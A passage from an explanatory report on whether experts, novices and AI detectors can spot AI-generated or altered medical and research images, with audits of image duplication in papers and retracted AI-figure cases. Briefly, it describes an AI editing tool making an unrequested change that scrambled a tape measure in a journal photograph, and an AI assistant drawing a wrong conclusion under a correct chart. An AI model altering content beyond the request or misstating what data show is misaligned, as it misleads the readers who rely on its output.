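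The most useful recent study covers scans rather than diagrams, but judging them takes the same kind of knowledge. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (with Nano Banana Pro) to generate 220 brain, neck and spine images of children from simple prompts like those a trainee might write. In February and March 2026, eight specialist radiologists judged whether each image was accurate enough for teaching. A majority accepted 14 of the 110 GPT-5 images and 5 of the 110 Gemini images.

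Many of Gemini's errors were obvious to a specialist. Some of its brain images showed ribs around the brain, and it consistently produced the right type of scan in only 2 of 22 scenarios. Yet Nano Banana Pro, a Gemini model, had been the best of ten models at drawing infographics in *IGENBENCH*, so skill with titles and legends is a poor guide to how well a model draws anatomy. GPT-5's images looked more realistic, and all eight radiologists accepted one of its images of a skull fracture.

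### Are less expert raters more lenient?

Temsah and colleagues report what share of each rating came from each profession. The approximate rates below come from dividing those shares by the number of ratings each group gave.

| Raters | Called the anatomy fabricated | Called the labels useless | Called the image attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology experts | 93% | 98% | 3% |
| Other medical faculty | 81% | 95% | 12% |
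| Paediatricians | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Students, interns and residents | 75% | 84% | 33% |
| Nurses | 70% | 48% | 42% |

The less specialized raters were more lenient, but even nurses rejected the anatomy 70% of the time and never called an image fully accurate. The students, interns and residents called images fully accurate in about 6% of their ratings, compared with 1% for the cardiology experts.

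Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap between nurses and cardiology experts was 23 points for anatomy but 50 points for labels, even though most of the labels were misspelled or in the wrong place, and people can spot a misspelling without training in cardiology. Nurses may have been more willing to accept a rough label as partly useful, while the experts expected something they could put in a lecture. There were only four nurses, so one or two generous raters could also have widened the gap considerably.

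A study of eye images found an even clearer split by experience. In *Assessing the quality and educational applicability of AI-generated anterior segment images*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's Sora to make photograph-like images of a normal eye and 39 eye conditions. Ten junior ophthalmologists, with less than ten years' experience, and ten senior ones, with more, rated the images from 1 to 5. When asked whether the images were realistic enough for teaching, junior doctors typically gave a 5 and senior doctors a 3. Junior doctors also gave higher scores on the other four measures, including the accuracy of the accompanying text.

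The difference was large, but the statistical test compared scores for the 40 sets of images, not for the 20 doctors. Its very small p-values are therefore weak evidence that the difference would be as large between another ten junior and ten senior doctors.

The more expert raters may have noticed more errors or just been stricter. Neither study had enough correct images to tell which. Yang and colleagues included no real photographs, and almost all of the heart images were flawed.

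Some evidence points towards strictness. Junior doctors agreed with each other about which conditions looked least realistic almost as much as senior doctors did (0.38 versus 0.42, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). This suggests the junior doctors were responding to real differences between images, although the two groups may have ranked them differently.

The hand-surgery reviewers also ranged from a student to a fellow, but their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). A detailed scoring guide may have narrowed any gap between them. The errors were also often obvious, and some of the images no longer looked like a human hand. A student might be much worse at spotting a single misplaced tendon.

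### When a clear drawing is wrong

Neatness is a reasonable sign of accuracy in a professional medical illustration, because the illustrator needs subject knowledge as well as drawing skill, and experts usually review the work. It is a much weaker sign in AI-generated images. *Beyond Pattern Recognition* (2026), a viewpoint article, explains that models like DALL-E associate words with visual patterns but have no knowledge of how anatomy works. A model can learn to reproduce a textbook's shading and layout without learning where a nerve runs.

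In studies that scored appearance and accuracy separately, the two scores sometimes differed widely. The table adds results from *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Craniofacial Anatomy* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), in which four medically trained reviewers rated 736 images of the head and face.

| Images | Clarity or visual appeal | Anatomical accuracy |
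|---|---|---|
| Corneal transplants, human artist | 2.75 out of 3 | 2.94 out of 3 |
| Corneal transplants, DALL-E 3 | 2.19 out of 3 | 0.38 out of 3 |
| Hand surgery, DALL-E | 2.00 out of 2 | 0.80 out of 2 |
| Hand surgery, Gemini | 1.99 out of 2 | 0.54 out of 2 |
| Hand surgery, Craiyon | 1.14 out of 2 | 0.06 out of 2 |
| Head and face, Midjourney | 3.53 out of 5 | 2.63 out of 5 |
| Head and face, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 1.34 out of 5 | 1.33 out of 5 |

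Appearance was some guide to accuracy with the weakest models, since Craiyon and Stable Diffusion 2.0 did badly on both measures. It was much less useful with the better models. Four of the six hand-surgery generators scored 1.99 or 2.00 for clarity, so a reviewer couldn't have used clarity to pick the most accurate.

The gap also depended on how specialized the anatomy was. Midjourney's images of the surface of the head and face scored 3.92 for appearance and 3.78 for anatomical detail, while its images of blood vessels scored 3.14 and 1.88. Most people know what a face looks like, but few know the route of the arteries underneath, so ordinary readers would have the most trouble checking the least reliable images.

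These gaps show that a clear image can be badly wrong, but they don't show that clarity misleads people. If anything, it didn't mislead the expert raters, who gave the same image high marks for clarity and low marks for anatomy. It probably helped that they rated the two separately, and the hand-surgery form specified that clarity was not a grade of accuracy.

In the heart study, ratings of whether an image was suitable for teaching correlated more strongly with its attractiveness (0.57) than with its anatomical accuracy (0.50), so attractiveness may have influenced the raters' judgment. But raters who score everything generously would also produce correlations like these. A proper test would show people the same error in a polished diagram and in a rough one, which none of these studies did.

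An AI rater also scored AI-made images too highly. When Moin and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to mark the corneal images, it gave the AI-made ones 10 out of 15, about twice the human reviewers' score.

Patients would probably notice fewer errors than these raters did, even if they knew as much anatomy. A patient reading a leaflet about hand surgery isn't asked whether the anatomy is correct and is trying to find out what the operation involves, much as the radiologists who missed a gorilla were looking for nodules. Duggan and colleagues included no patients, and Wang and colleagues found that most studies evaluate the images themselves and few test what learners take from them.

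One experiment gave novices diagrams with planted errors as a teaching exercise. For *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to make three images of the eye, each with one error, such as blood vessels in a part of the retina that has none. Sixty-six students, 29 of them with no medical background, saw each image beside a correct one and tried to find the error. The researchers measured knowledge, satisfaction and workload, but not how many errors the students found.

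The non-medical students rated their own performance at 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for similar students who had labelled ordinary diagrams instead. They also scored about 8 points higher out of 100 on the knowledge test, after adjustment for earlier scores, but this difference could have been due to chance. A novice's high self-rating is therefore weak evidence that they have learned enough to check a diagram.

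### How often raters disagree

Even people with the right knowledge often disagree about whether an image is acceptable. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generated Photorealistic Images of Human Anatomy*, Muhr, Pan and colleagues (2024) had four annotators mark errors such as extra fingers and disconnected limbs in pictures of people. The annotators had a manual with examples and were instructed to mark only errors they could see at first glance. Two people checked each of 60 images, and their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the measure (0 is chance). The errors involved ordinary anatomy, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't have been the main problem. The annotators had to decide what counted as an error and how serious it was.

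Some studies report much higher agreement, but the figures can be misleading. Haider and colleagues give a reliability of 0.86 for the head and face ratings, which is the reliability of four reviewers' average score. A standard formula (Spearman-Brown) converts it to the reliability of one reviewer:

one reviewer = 0.86 ÷ (4 − 3 × 0.86) ≈ 0.61

Part of that agreement came from the reviewers all giving Stable Diffusion low marks. For DALL-E 3 alone, the agreement figure for the four reviewers' average was 0.81, which implies about 0.51 for a single reviewer and 0.68 for the average of two. A developer relying on one expert would get a fairly noisy score, and averaging in a second expert's rating would make it quite a lot more reliable.

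Reviewers may disagree more as images become more realistic. The eight radiologists agreed fairly well about Gemini's cartoon-like scans (a kappa of 0.62) but much less about GPT-5's more realistic ones (0.33). Of the 110 GPT-5 images, 59 were judged good enough for teaching by at least one radiologist, but only 14 by a majority. For the other 45 of those 59, a teacher who asked just one of these radiologists could have got either answer.

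## Tests of scientists on fabricated research images

Research images are harder to check against existing knowledge than anatomical scans, because they usually show something nobody knew before. A radiologist knows what a head looks like and can reject a scan with ribs around the brain. But if an experiment tested whether a drug lowers the amount of a protein, a reviewer can't tell from general knowledge whether the image shows the right result.

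### What the images show

A western blot shows which samples contain a particular protein. Each sample has its own column, and a band in the column means the protein is there. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* explains that the pattern and intensity of the bands also indicate how much protein there is. Suppose a paper claims that a drug suppresses a protein that tumours need, and its blot has a strong band for untreated cells and a faint one for treated cells. If someone swapped the two bands, the blot would show the drug increasing the protein, and the image need not look odd.

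Histology images show thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Researchers use them to judge, for example, whether a kidney is damaged or how aggressive a tumour is. Replacing a damaged structure in the image with a healthy one could make a harmful treatment look safe.

A blot with reversed bands is both altered and wrong, so judging whether an image is authentic is closer to judging whether it is correct here than in most experiments on edited photographs. But the participants only had to say whether each image was real or AI-made.

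### Students and kidney tissue

In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) provide a baseline from an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their online survey, 816 people looked at eight genuine images of mouse kidney tissue and eight AI-generated ones, one at a time. The 290 people who were new to histology classified 54.5% correctly, and the 526 with some experience classified 69.3% correctly. Both groups recognized fake images about as well as genuine ones. Experience helped quite a lot, as d′, a measure of how well people can tell the two kinds of image apart, works out at about 0.2 for the newcomers and 1.0 for the experienced group.

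Hartung and colleagues classed people as "experts" if they said they were familiar with histological images. Most of this group were probably undergraduates, and their average age was 23. The researchers expect an experienced pathologist to do better.

*Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals* reports a small test in which four pathologists with experience of a type of kidney cancer looked at 40 real and 40 AI-made image patches of tumour tissue. They were no better than chance at telling the real patches from the fakes, though they graded the tumours well, agreeing with the study's grading model on 92% of the patches.

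Image quality made a clear difference in the student experiment. Half of the fakes were cruder, because the model had fewer real examples to learn from. The odds ratios that Hartung and colleagues report imply roughly these rates:

| | Genuine images flagged | Cruder fakes flagged | Better fakes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to histology | 46% | 62% | 49% |
| Some experience | 31% | 76% | 63% |

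The newcomers were close to guessing on the better fakes, and their overall score was above chance mostly because they spotted more of the cruder ones. There were only four fakes of each quality, so one unusually obvious image could have shifted these rates. But doctors judging pictures of bowel polyps showed a similar pattern in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*. They recognized nearly all the fakes from an older type of image model, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from a newer type for real photographs or altered copies of real ones.

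### Blots and tumours with reversed results

*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether scientists notice a falsified result. The researchers used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 images from 16 published studies. Each altered image looked like the original but changed the apparent direction of the result. Some of the images were western blots, and the rest showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals, where a difference in size between groups can be the main evidence that a treatment works.

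The reviewers were 24 researchers with PhD-level training and more than five years' experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. All of them actively reviewed papers for journals and knew these kinds of image well. On average they judged 50.5% of the images correctly. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and correctly passed 61.5% of the genuine images. (With equal numbers of each, those two rates would give 50.0%. The difference is too small to matter.)

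Passing 61.5% of the genuine images means wrongly flagging the other 38.5%, which is exactly the share of forgeries they flagged. So:

d′ = z(0.385) − z(0.385) = 0

A flag from these reviewers therefore gives no information about whether an image is forged. A flag multiplies the odds of forgery by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.385 ÷ 0.385, or 1. If 50 of 1,000 images were forged, the reviewers would flag about 19 of the forgeries and 366 of the genuine images. About 5% of the flagged images would be forged, the same share as in the full set.

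Reviewers differed a lot in how many images they flagged, but much less in accuracy. The standard deviation was 18.9 points for the hit rate and 17.7 for the share of genuine images passed. If these had varied independently, the standard deviation of accuracy would have been about 13 points, but it was 6.9. Reviewers who caught more forgeries mostly did so by flagging more images of both kinds, so choosing the reviewer with the highest hit rate would have been a poor way to find an accurate one.

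Luo and colleagues also ran the images through three commercial AI detectors. They measured each detector's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random forgery a higher score than a random genuine image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 0.790 | 0.695–0.885 |
| Is It AI | 0.733 | 0.645–0.821 |
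| Illuminarty | 0.485 | 0.372–0.598 |

The top two tools were clearly better than Illuminarty, but not reliably different from each other. Under the simple model of signal detection, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, so if a journal set AI or Not to flag 10% of genuine images, it would catch about 44% of forgeries. Among 1,000 images with 50 forgeries, it would make 22 correct flags and 95 false ones, each of which could lead to an investigation of an honest researcher. Luo and colleagues concluded that none of the tools had a threshold suitable for routine use. The developers designed the tools mainly for general images, not blots, and may change them without notice.

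### How far the result applies

Luo and colleagues discarded unconvincing forgeries before the test. A dishonest author would do the same, so the test is a reasonable measure of whether fraud would get past a reviewer. It is a poor guide to whether reviewers would catch accidental changes, such as an assistant altering a band while tidying up a blot for a slide, because nobody has selected those for being convincing.

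The results also cover only two kinds of image. Each reviewer judged several images and several reviewers judged each image, so the answers aren't independent, and Luo and colleagues treat the averages as descriptive. The reviewers' true average could be somewhat above chance, but it is much less likely to match that of the experienced students, at least on these images.

The reviewers had no training in spotting forgeries and no original data to compare the images with. Training might help, but if it raised their d′ by only 0.36, as it did for Kamali and colleagues' analysts, they would still do much worse than the two better detectors. Original data could help more, because a forger would have to falsify the data too.

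In other ways the test was easier than real peer review, because half of the images were forged and the reviewers knew they were judging authenticity. Peer reviewers normally aren't looking for forgeries. The editorial *Nanomaterials research in the age of AI-generated images* (2025) explains that *Nature Nanotechnology* does not ask its reviewers to check data for manipulation, because science is based on trust.

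An experiment on X-rays suggests that it matters whether reviewers know to look for fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, half of them AI-made, without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 7 of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-made images. Once they knew that some were fake, they classified 75% of the images correctly.

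A survey of materials scientists, often cited alongside these results, is harder to interpret. According to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), a research cluster at the University of Hamburg, 250 scientists labelled microscope images "real", "fake" or "unsure", and could not tell real images from most of the fakes. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* puts their accuracy at 40% to 51% and calls this indistinguishable from chance. But because the scientists could answer "unsure", the chance level is not necessarily 50%. If "unsure" counts as wrong, someone who chooses it for a fifth of the images and labels 60% of the rest correctly will score 48%, despite having some ability to tell the images apart.

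### Radiologists caught few fakes but raised few false alarms

Specialists can detect fakes from the same image model at better than chance. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fakes from GPT-Image-2 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0) and Google's Nano Banana Pro. The radiologists caught 45% of the fakes, not much more than the 38.5% in the experiment on blots and tumours. But they wrongly flagged only 7.6% of the real X-rays, so their d′ was about 1.3 instead of zero.

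Fakes based on a real X-ray were caught less often than those the models drew from a description alone (34% against 56%). GPT-Image-2's versions of real X-rays were caught least often, at 30%. That hit rate is lower than the one for blots and tumours, but the d′ is still about 0.9.

| Who judged what | Genuine images flagged | Fakes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, kidney tissue | 46% | 55% | 0.2 |
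| Students with experience, kidney tissue | 31% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Researchers, blots and tumours | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Radiologists, all fake X-rays | 8% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Radiologists, real X-rays altered by GPT-Image-2 | 8% | 30% | 0.9 |

The radiologists may have done better because they look at chest X-rays every working day. An X-ray also contains ribs, lungs and a heart, all of which a model has to get right, whereas a blot may be little more than a few grey bands. Selecting successful forgeries probably also made the blots and tumours harder to judge. The radiologists' set was 80% fake, which may have changed how readily they flagged an image, although their false-alarm rate stayed low.

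When a radiologist had missed an altered X-ray, Wang and colleagues showed it again beside a real one with the same disease and asked which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly 79% of the time for X-rays altered with GPT-Image-2 and 84% for Nano Banana Pro, with individual scores ranging from 61% to 98%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Journal reviewers rarely have a matching image known to be real for comparison.

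### More experience doesn't reliably help

Some familiarity with a type of image helped the students, but more years of practice seem to add little. In the X-ray experiment that RSNA describes, the radiologists had up to 40 years' experience, but their years of experience did not correlate with their accuracy. Specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists, so the kind of experience may matter more than the amount.

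Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, tested 53 doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors caught 66% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 20% of the real ones. Those who had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies were more accurate than those who had done more, but the less experienced group had only seven doctors.

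Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, found a larger gap among 31 dermatologists. Each looked at three real photographs and one AI-generated image of facial vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their pigment. Eight of the nine trainees identified the fake, compared with 8 of the 19 senior dermatologists and none of the three leading vitiligo specialists. Overall scores imply that the trainees wrongly flagged about 44% of the real photographs, compared with about 60% for the senior dermatologists and 67% for the specialists, so the trainees didn't do better just by being more suspicious.

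This result shows that people can be very good at recognizing a disease and still fail to notice that a picture of it is fake. It can't show that expertise makes people worse at spotting fakes, because the test used only one fake image. The trainees were also younger and may have been more used to AI images.

### Looking for biology that can't be right

Luo and colleagues propose that peer reviewers look for biological implausibility, because forgeries no longer reliably contain the old signs of tampering, such as duplicated patches. Their examples are a protein band at the wrong molecular weight and a tumour that grows impossibly fast, and they write that AI often makes such mistakes. The reviewers' check would be the last of three, after journals had collected the original images and screened the files' metadata.

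Luo and colleagues did not test the proposal, because they did not tell their reviewers to look for impossible results. The reviewers knew the biology and were free to use it, but they still performed at chance. A proper test would give one group that instruction and compare its hits and false alarms with those of a group without it.

The vitiligo experiment provides the closest evidence. The AI-made face had several biological faults, including eyebrows and stubble that kept their colour where the skin beneath had lost it. After Shapiro and colleagues revealed which image was fake, all three specialists pointed out, unprompted, that the hair should have whitened. None of the trainees did. They mentioned odd texture or digital noise instead. So the specialists had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it. An instruction to check the biology might have helped them, although faults are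 much easier to find once you know an image is fake.

The investigator Sholto David ran a similar check on published papers, according to *Science "detective" finds "impossible proteins" in hundreds of papers* (Wen Lele, 2026), a Chinese news report. He listed 20 common cell lines that cannot make certain proteins, then searched for papers with blots that showed those proteins anyway. He found 221. In 49 of them, the protein caspase-3 appeared in a breast cancer cell line that lacks a working gene for it. The check takes time and a list of such cell lines, but no skill at spotting forgeries. It can't show why a blot is wrong, because contaminated cells or an antibody that sticks to the wrong protein could produce the same band. David doesn't know how many of the papers were fraudulent.

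Reversed results may be the hardest forgeries to catch by checking images against textbook biology. If a drug could plausibly either raise or lower a protein, a forged blot can show the opposite of what happened and still be biologically possible, with the right protein at the right weight.

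## Audits of published figures, and cases where review failed

In the experiments on blots and X-rays, the researchers knew which images were fake. Auditors of published research don't know in advance which figures are wrong, so they have to search papers for errors that authors, editors and peer reviewers missed. These searches show what gets past review, but not what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody counted the errors caught before publication.

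### A search of 20,621 papers by eye

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) looked for one kind of error, in which the same image, or part of it, was presented as the result of two different experiments. Their sample was 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Bik looked through the photographic images in every paper, including blots, microscope images and pictures of culture plates. When something looked wrong, she adjusted the colours in her Mac's standard image viewer. Her two colleagues then checked each suspect paper independently, and a paper was counted as containing a duplication only if all three agreed.

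Bik and colleagues found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, 3.8% of those they checked. In 230 of these, an identical image appeared twice, which can easily happen by accident when someone assembles a figure. In 356, the second copy was shifted, rotated or flipped. The other 196 contained altered images, such as ones with bands or groups of cells copied from one place to another. They considered the last two kinds somewhat more likely to be misconduct, because they take deliberate effort.

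All three agreed on 90.4% of the papers Bik had picked out, which implies that she flagged about 865. If the roughly 83 they didn't confirm were sound, her false-alarm rate was only about 0.4%. Her hit rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the duplications in the papers she screened.

A peer reviewer could have found any of these duplications without the source data, because both copies were in the same paper. But reviewers normally read a paper for its argument, while Bik was comparing images. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected all images for manipulation before publication, had the lowest duplication rate of the 40 journals, at 0.3%, and the *International Journal of Oncology* had the highest, at 12.4%. This suggests that reviewers can catch many duplications if asked to look for them, although authors may also take more care with a journal that checks images,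 or avoid it.

Having more authors didn't seem to help. Papers with duplications had about seven authors on average, which was not detectably different from the average for papers without them. Bik and colleagues suggest that most authors work only on their own part of a paper, so they don't catch mistakes in the rest.

### Later audits

Later audits have generally found higher rates. Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, ran software on 1,364 randomly chosen open-access papers, had experts verify the results, and found suspect images in 5.7% of the papers. The sample included papers with no images. Among the 299 papers with gel images (including western blots), the rate was 21.7%.

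*A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* compares searching for duplicated images by eye and with software. One person searched 715 papers by eye, then searched them again with a program that finds duplicated images. Together, the searches found 115 papers with duplications, 41 of which the search by eye had missed. Someone looking specifically for duplications therefore found at most 64% of the affected papers by eye, since both searches may have missed some.

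Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, describe a year of image checks at the American Society for Microbiology's journals. Staff used software to screen 2,627 manuscripts that editors had already accepted and confirmed duplications in 248 of them. Most duplications were unintentional, such as a placeholder image that somebody forgot to replace.

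*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate. The team classed 243 of 608 articles as problematic, nearly all because of their images. They had set out to review treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, but none had become an effective treatment for patients. The team found this implausible, so they checked the images, first by eye in a random sample of 80 articles and then with software in all 608.

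| Audit | What they searched | How | Papers with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bik and colleagues | 20,621 papers mentioning western blots | By eye | 3.8% |
| Bucci | 1,364 random open-access papers | Software, then experts | 5.7% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | 2,627 accepted manuscripts with suitable images | Software, then staff | 9.4% |
| *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* | 715 papers with images | By eye, then with software | 16% |
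| Aquarius and colleagues | 608 animal studies on one kind of brain injury | By eye and with software | 40% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues report a rate of 3.9% and conclude that duplication has not increased since the 2016 audit. But they divided the 248 manuscripts by all 6,416 that the journals accepted, including those that nobody screened. Dividing by the 2,627 screened manuscripts gives 9.4%, which is the better figure to compare with the 2016 audit, because Bik and colleagues had also chosen papers likely to contain such images. The higher rate doesn't show that duplication has become more common either, because the search methods differed.

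The error rate an audit finds also depends heavily on what it counts as a problem. Bik and colleagues cite an audit by Oksvold that found duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, but they found problems in only 6.8% of the 427 papers they screened from the same journals. They attribute much of the gap to Oksvold having counted images that authors had reused to show the same experiment, which doesn't change the result.

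### Why the true rates are higher

Every audit in the table gives a lower bound for the errors in its papers. Bik and colleagues looked only for duplications within a single paper, so they would have missed an image copied from another paper. This is a large omission, because 133 of the articles that Aquarius and colleagues examined contained an image that overlapped with one in a different article. A peer reviewer can't see that kind of duplication without knowing the other article.

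Software also misses duplications that people find, including some that Aquarius and colleagues caught only by eye. They also point out that a researcher can photograph two separate areas of one tissue sample and label them as coming from two different animals. The photographs share no pixels, so neither a person nor a program can match them.

Auditors miss well-made fabrications for a similar reason. When they find a duplication, the matching copies are the evidence, but an image model can generate a new blot that matches nothing already published. The auditor then has to judge the image on its own. When Luo and colleagues tested researchers on AI-altered blots and tumours, the researchers did no better than chance. A low rate of duplications in recent papers would therefore be weak evidence that their images are sound.

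These rates don't apply to charts. Bik and colleagues left out bar and line graphs, and the software at the microbiology journals couldn't check them. None of the five audits would have caught a copied value in a spreadsheet or a bar at the wrong height.

### Charts about COVID-19 on Twitter

The largest audit of charts covers social media posts. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (2023), Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues collected tweets about COVID-19 from May 2020 to September 2021. They used two machine-learning models to find tweets that probably contained charts, took a random sample and removed the irrelevant ones by hand, which left 9,958 posts.

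The researchers first asked four people to rate how deceptive the charts in 400 posts were. Agreement was only 0.24 on a five-point scale and 0.35 with the ratings reduced to yes or no, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The raters had focused on different features of the charts, and their own views about the pandemic had influenced them. A developer who asks reviewers only whether a chart is "misleading" might have the same difficulty.

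Lisnic and colleagues therefore judged the conclusions people drew from the charts they posted. They counted a post as misleading if it used the chart to argue for an opinion and the argument contained a reasoning error. Of the 1,539 posts that argued for an opinion, 1,291 (84%) were misleading by this definition. These were only 13% of the full sample, because most posts just reported the numbers.

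Only 11% of the misleading posts broke a common design rule, for example by truncating an axis or using two different vertical axes. The rate was about the same, 13%, among posts without a reasoning error. The author had misread the chart in only ten posts.

The misleading posts usually went wrong in the conclusions they drew. About 54% claimed without good evidence that one thing had caused another, and about 45% cherry-picked data. One post compared US cases in July and August 2020 with the same weeks of 2021 and suggested that vaccination had failed. Its curves were accurate, but those weeks left out the sharp fall in cases during the first half of 2021.

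One researcher coded all 9,958 posts, so the 84% depends heavily on what that person considered a reasoning error. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026), which reuses the same posts, counts 2,373 of them as having a misleading element. That is nearly twice as many as the audit found, apparently because it includes charts that break a design rule without a faulty argument. The audit also can't show that truncated axes are harmless, since a chart may mislead readers who never post about it.

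Most of these charts came from governments, news organizations and data websites, and the audit wasn't about AI. But an AI assistant writing a report can also put a wrong conclusion under a correct chart. A reviewer who only checked the chart's values and axes against the source data would miss the error. To find it, they would also need to check whether the data support the conclusion.

### Three faulty figures that reached the public

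In November 2023, three researchers submitted a review article about sperm stem cells to *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* and disclosed that they had made its figures with Midjourney, an AI image generator. One figure showed a rat with a penis larger than its body, beside labels such as "testtomcels" and "dck". According to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*, three other figures, meant to show signalling pathways, also contained gibberish.

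*Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024) lists an editor and two reviewers. The journal accepted the article after 41 days, published it on 13 February 2024 and retracted it on 16 February, after readers had mocked the figures online. In its notice, *Retraction*, Frontiers gave only the general reason that the article fell short of its standards of "editorial and scientific rigor".

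Bik wrote in *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* (2024), on her blog Science Integrity Digest, that neither the editor nor the reviewers appeared to have looked at the figures. But Frontiers' investigation found that one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for revisions, according to *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024). The authors never responded, and the journal published the article anyway. One of the reviewers told the news site Motherboard that the publisher was responsible for deciding about AI-generated figures, as Slashdot's *Scientific Journal Publishes AI-Generated Rat With Gigantic Penis* reports.

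A similar figure appeared in *Scientific Reports* on 19 November 2025, in an article about using AI to diagnose autism. It showed a bicycle with an impossible seat, a parent whose legs merged with a slab, and the words "Factor Fexcectorn". The word "AUTISM" pointed to a small ball just outside someone's brain.

In No Breakthroughs' newsletter article *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, editor-in-chief Rafal Marszalek said that two independent reviewers had assessed the article over two rounds and supported accepting it. He attributed the outcome to "human error" in the editorial handling. The journal added a warning after nine days and retracted the article in December, according to Emory University's *Medical Frymbial*. The withdrawal notice for the preprint, *Bridging the Gap* (2025), confirms the retraction. Marszalek's stated reasons covered the article's methods as well as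 the figure. He kept the reviews confidential, so it isn't public whether either reviewer commented on the figure.

The third case was a set of charts that OpenAI showed when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In one, which compared how often two models deceived users in coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and the older model o3's was labeled 47.4%, but o3's bar was taller. In another chart, o3 and GPT-4o had different scores but bars of equal height, according to *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing*.

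Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's deception rate from 50% to 16.5%. Viewers could see that the bars contradicted their labels, but only someone with the test results could have known that the 50% label itself was wrong.

Nobody has shown that AI made these charts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them a "mega chart screwup" and blamed people who "were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. The case is therefore evidence about how a company checks its slides, not about AI-made charts in particular.

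### AI-altered photographs in 2026

On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black, branching casts that doctors had removed from the airways of a man exposed to a forest fire. A tape measure at the top of the image showed their size. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, noticed that the numbers between 30 and 40 were out of order, running 1, 3, something illegible, 4 and eventually 9.

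Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) describes how the authors used an AI tool to move the tape measure in the picture. One of them explained that it had been crooked and that they had only wanted a neater picture. They retracted the report on 29 April, though they maintain that the edit didn't change anything of clinical importance. The scrambled numbers on the tape are an example of an unrequested change, and they affected the part of the picture that readers would use to judge size. At least one news outlet had covered the case before the retraction, according to Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man's Lungs*.

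In January, the US channel MS NOW broadcast an AI-enhanced picture of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. The enhancement made him look more attractive, and the channel disclosed it only in a later correction, according to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026). A more flattering face can look entirely natural, so the obvious way to find the change is to compare the picture with another photograph of him.

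In March, several European news organizations discovered that they had published fake pictures of Iran. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traced the pictures to SalamPix, an Iranian agency that supplied a French agency, which then supplied other agencies. The Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures from its database on suspicion that some were AI-manipulated. RTL Nieuws, *Der Spiegel* and Deutsche Welle, Baig and Kietzmann's employer, had all used SalamPix images.

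Zooming in made some of the faults easy to find. A street scene had writing in no known language, and a gunman wore two different shoes. But DW receives an average of 140,000 pictures a day from agencies. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 390 hours, which would require nearly 50 people working eight-hour days. News organizations rely on the agencies to check the pictures first, and German law generally allows this.

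### Failure to look and failure to see

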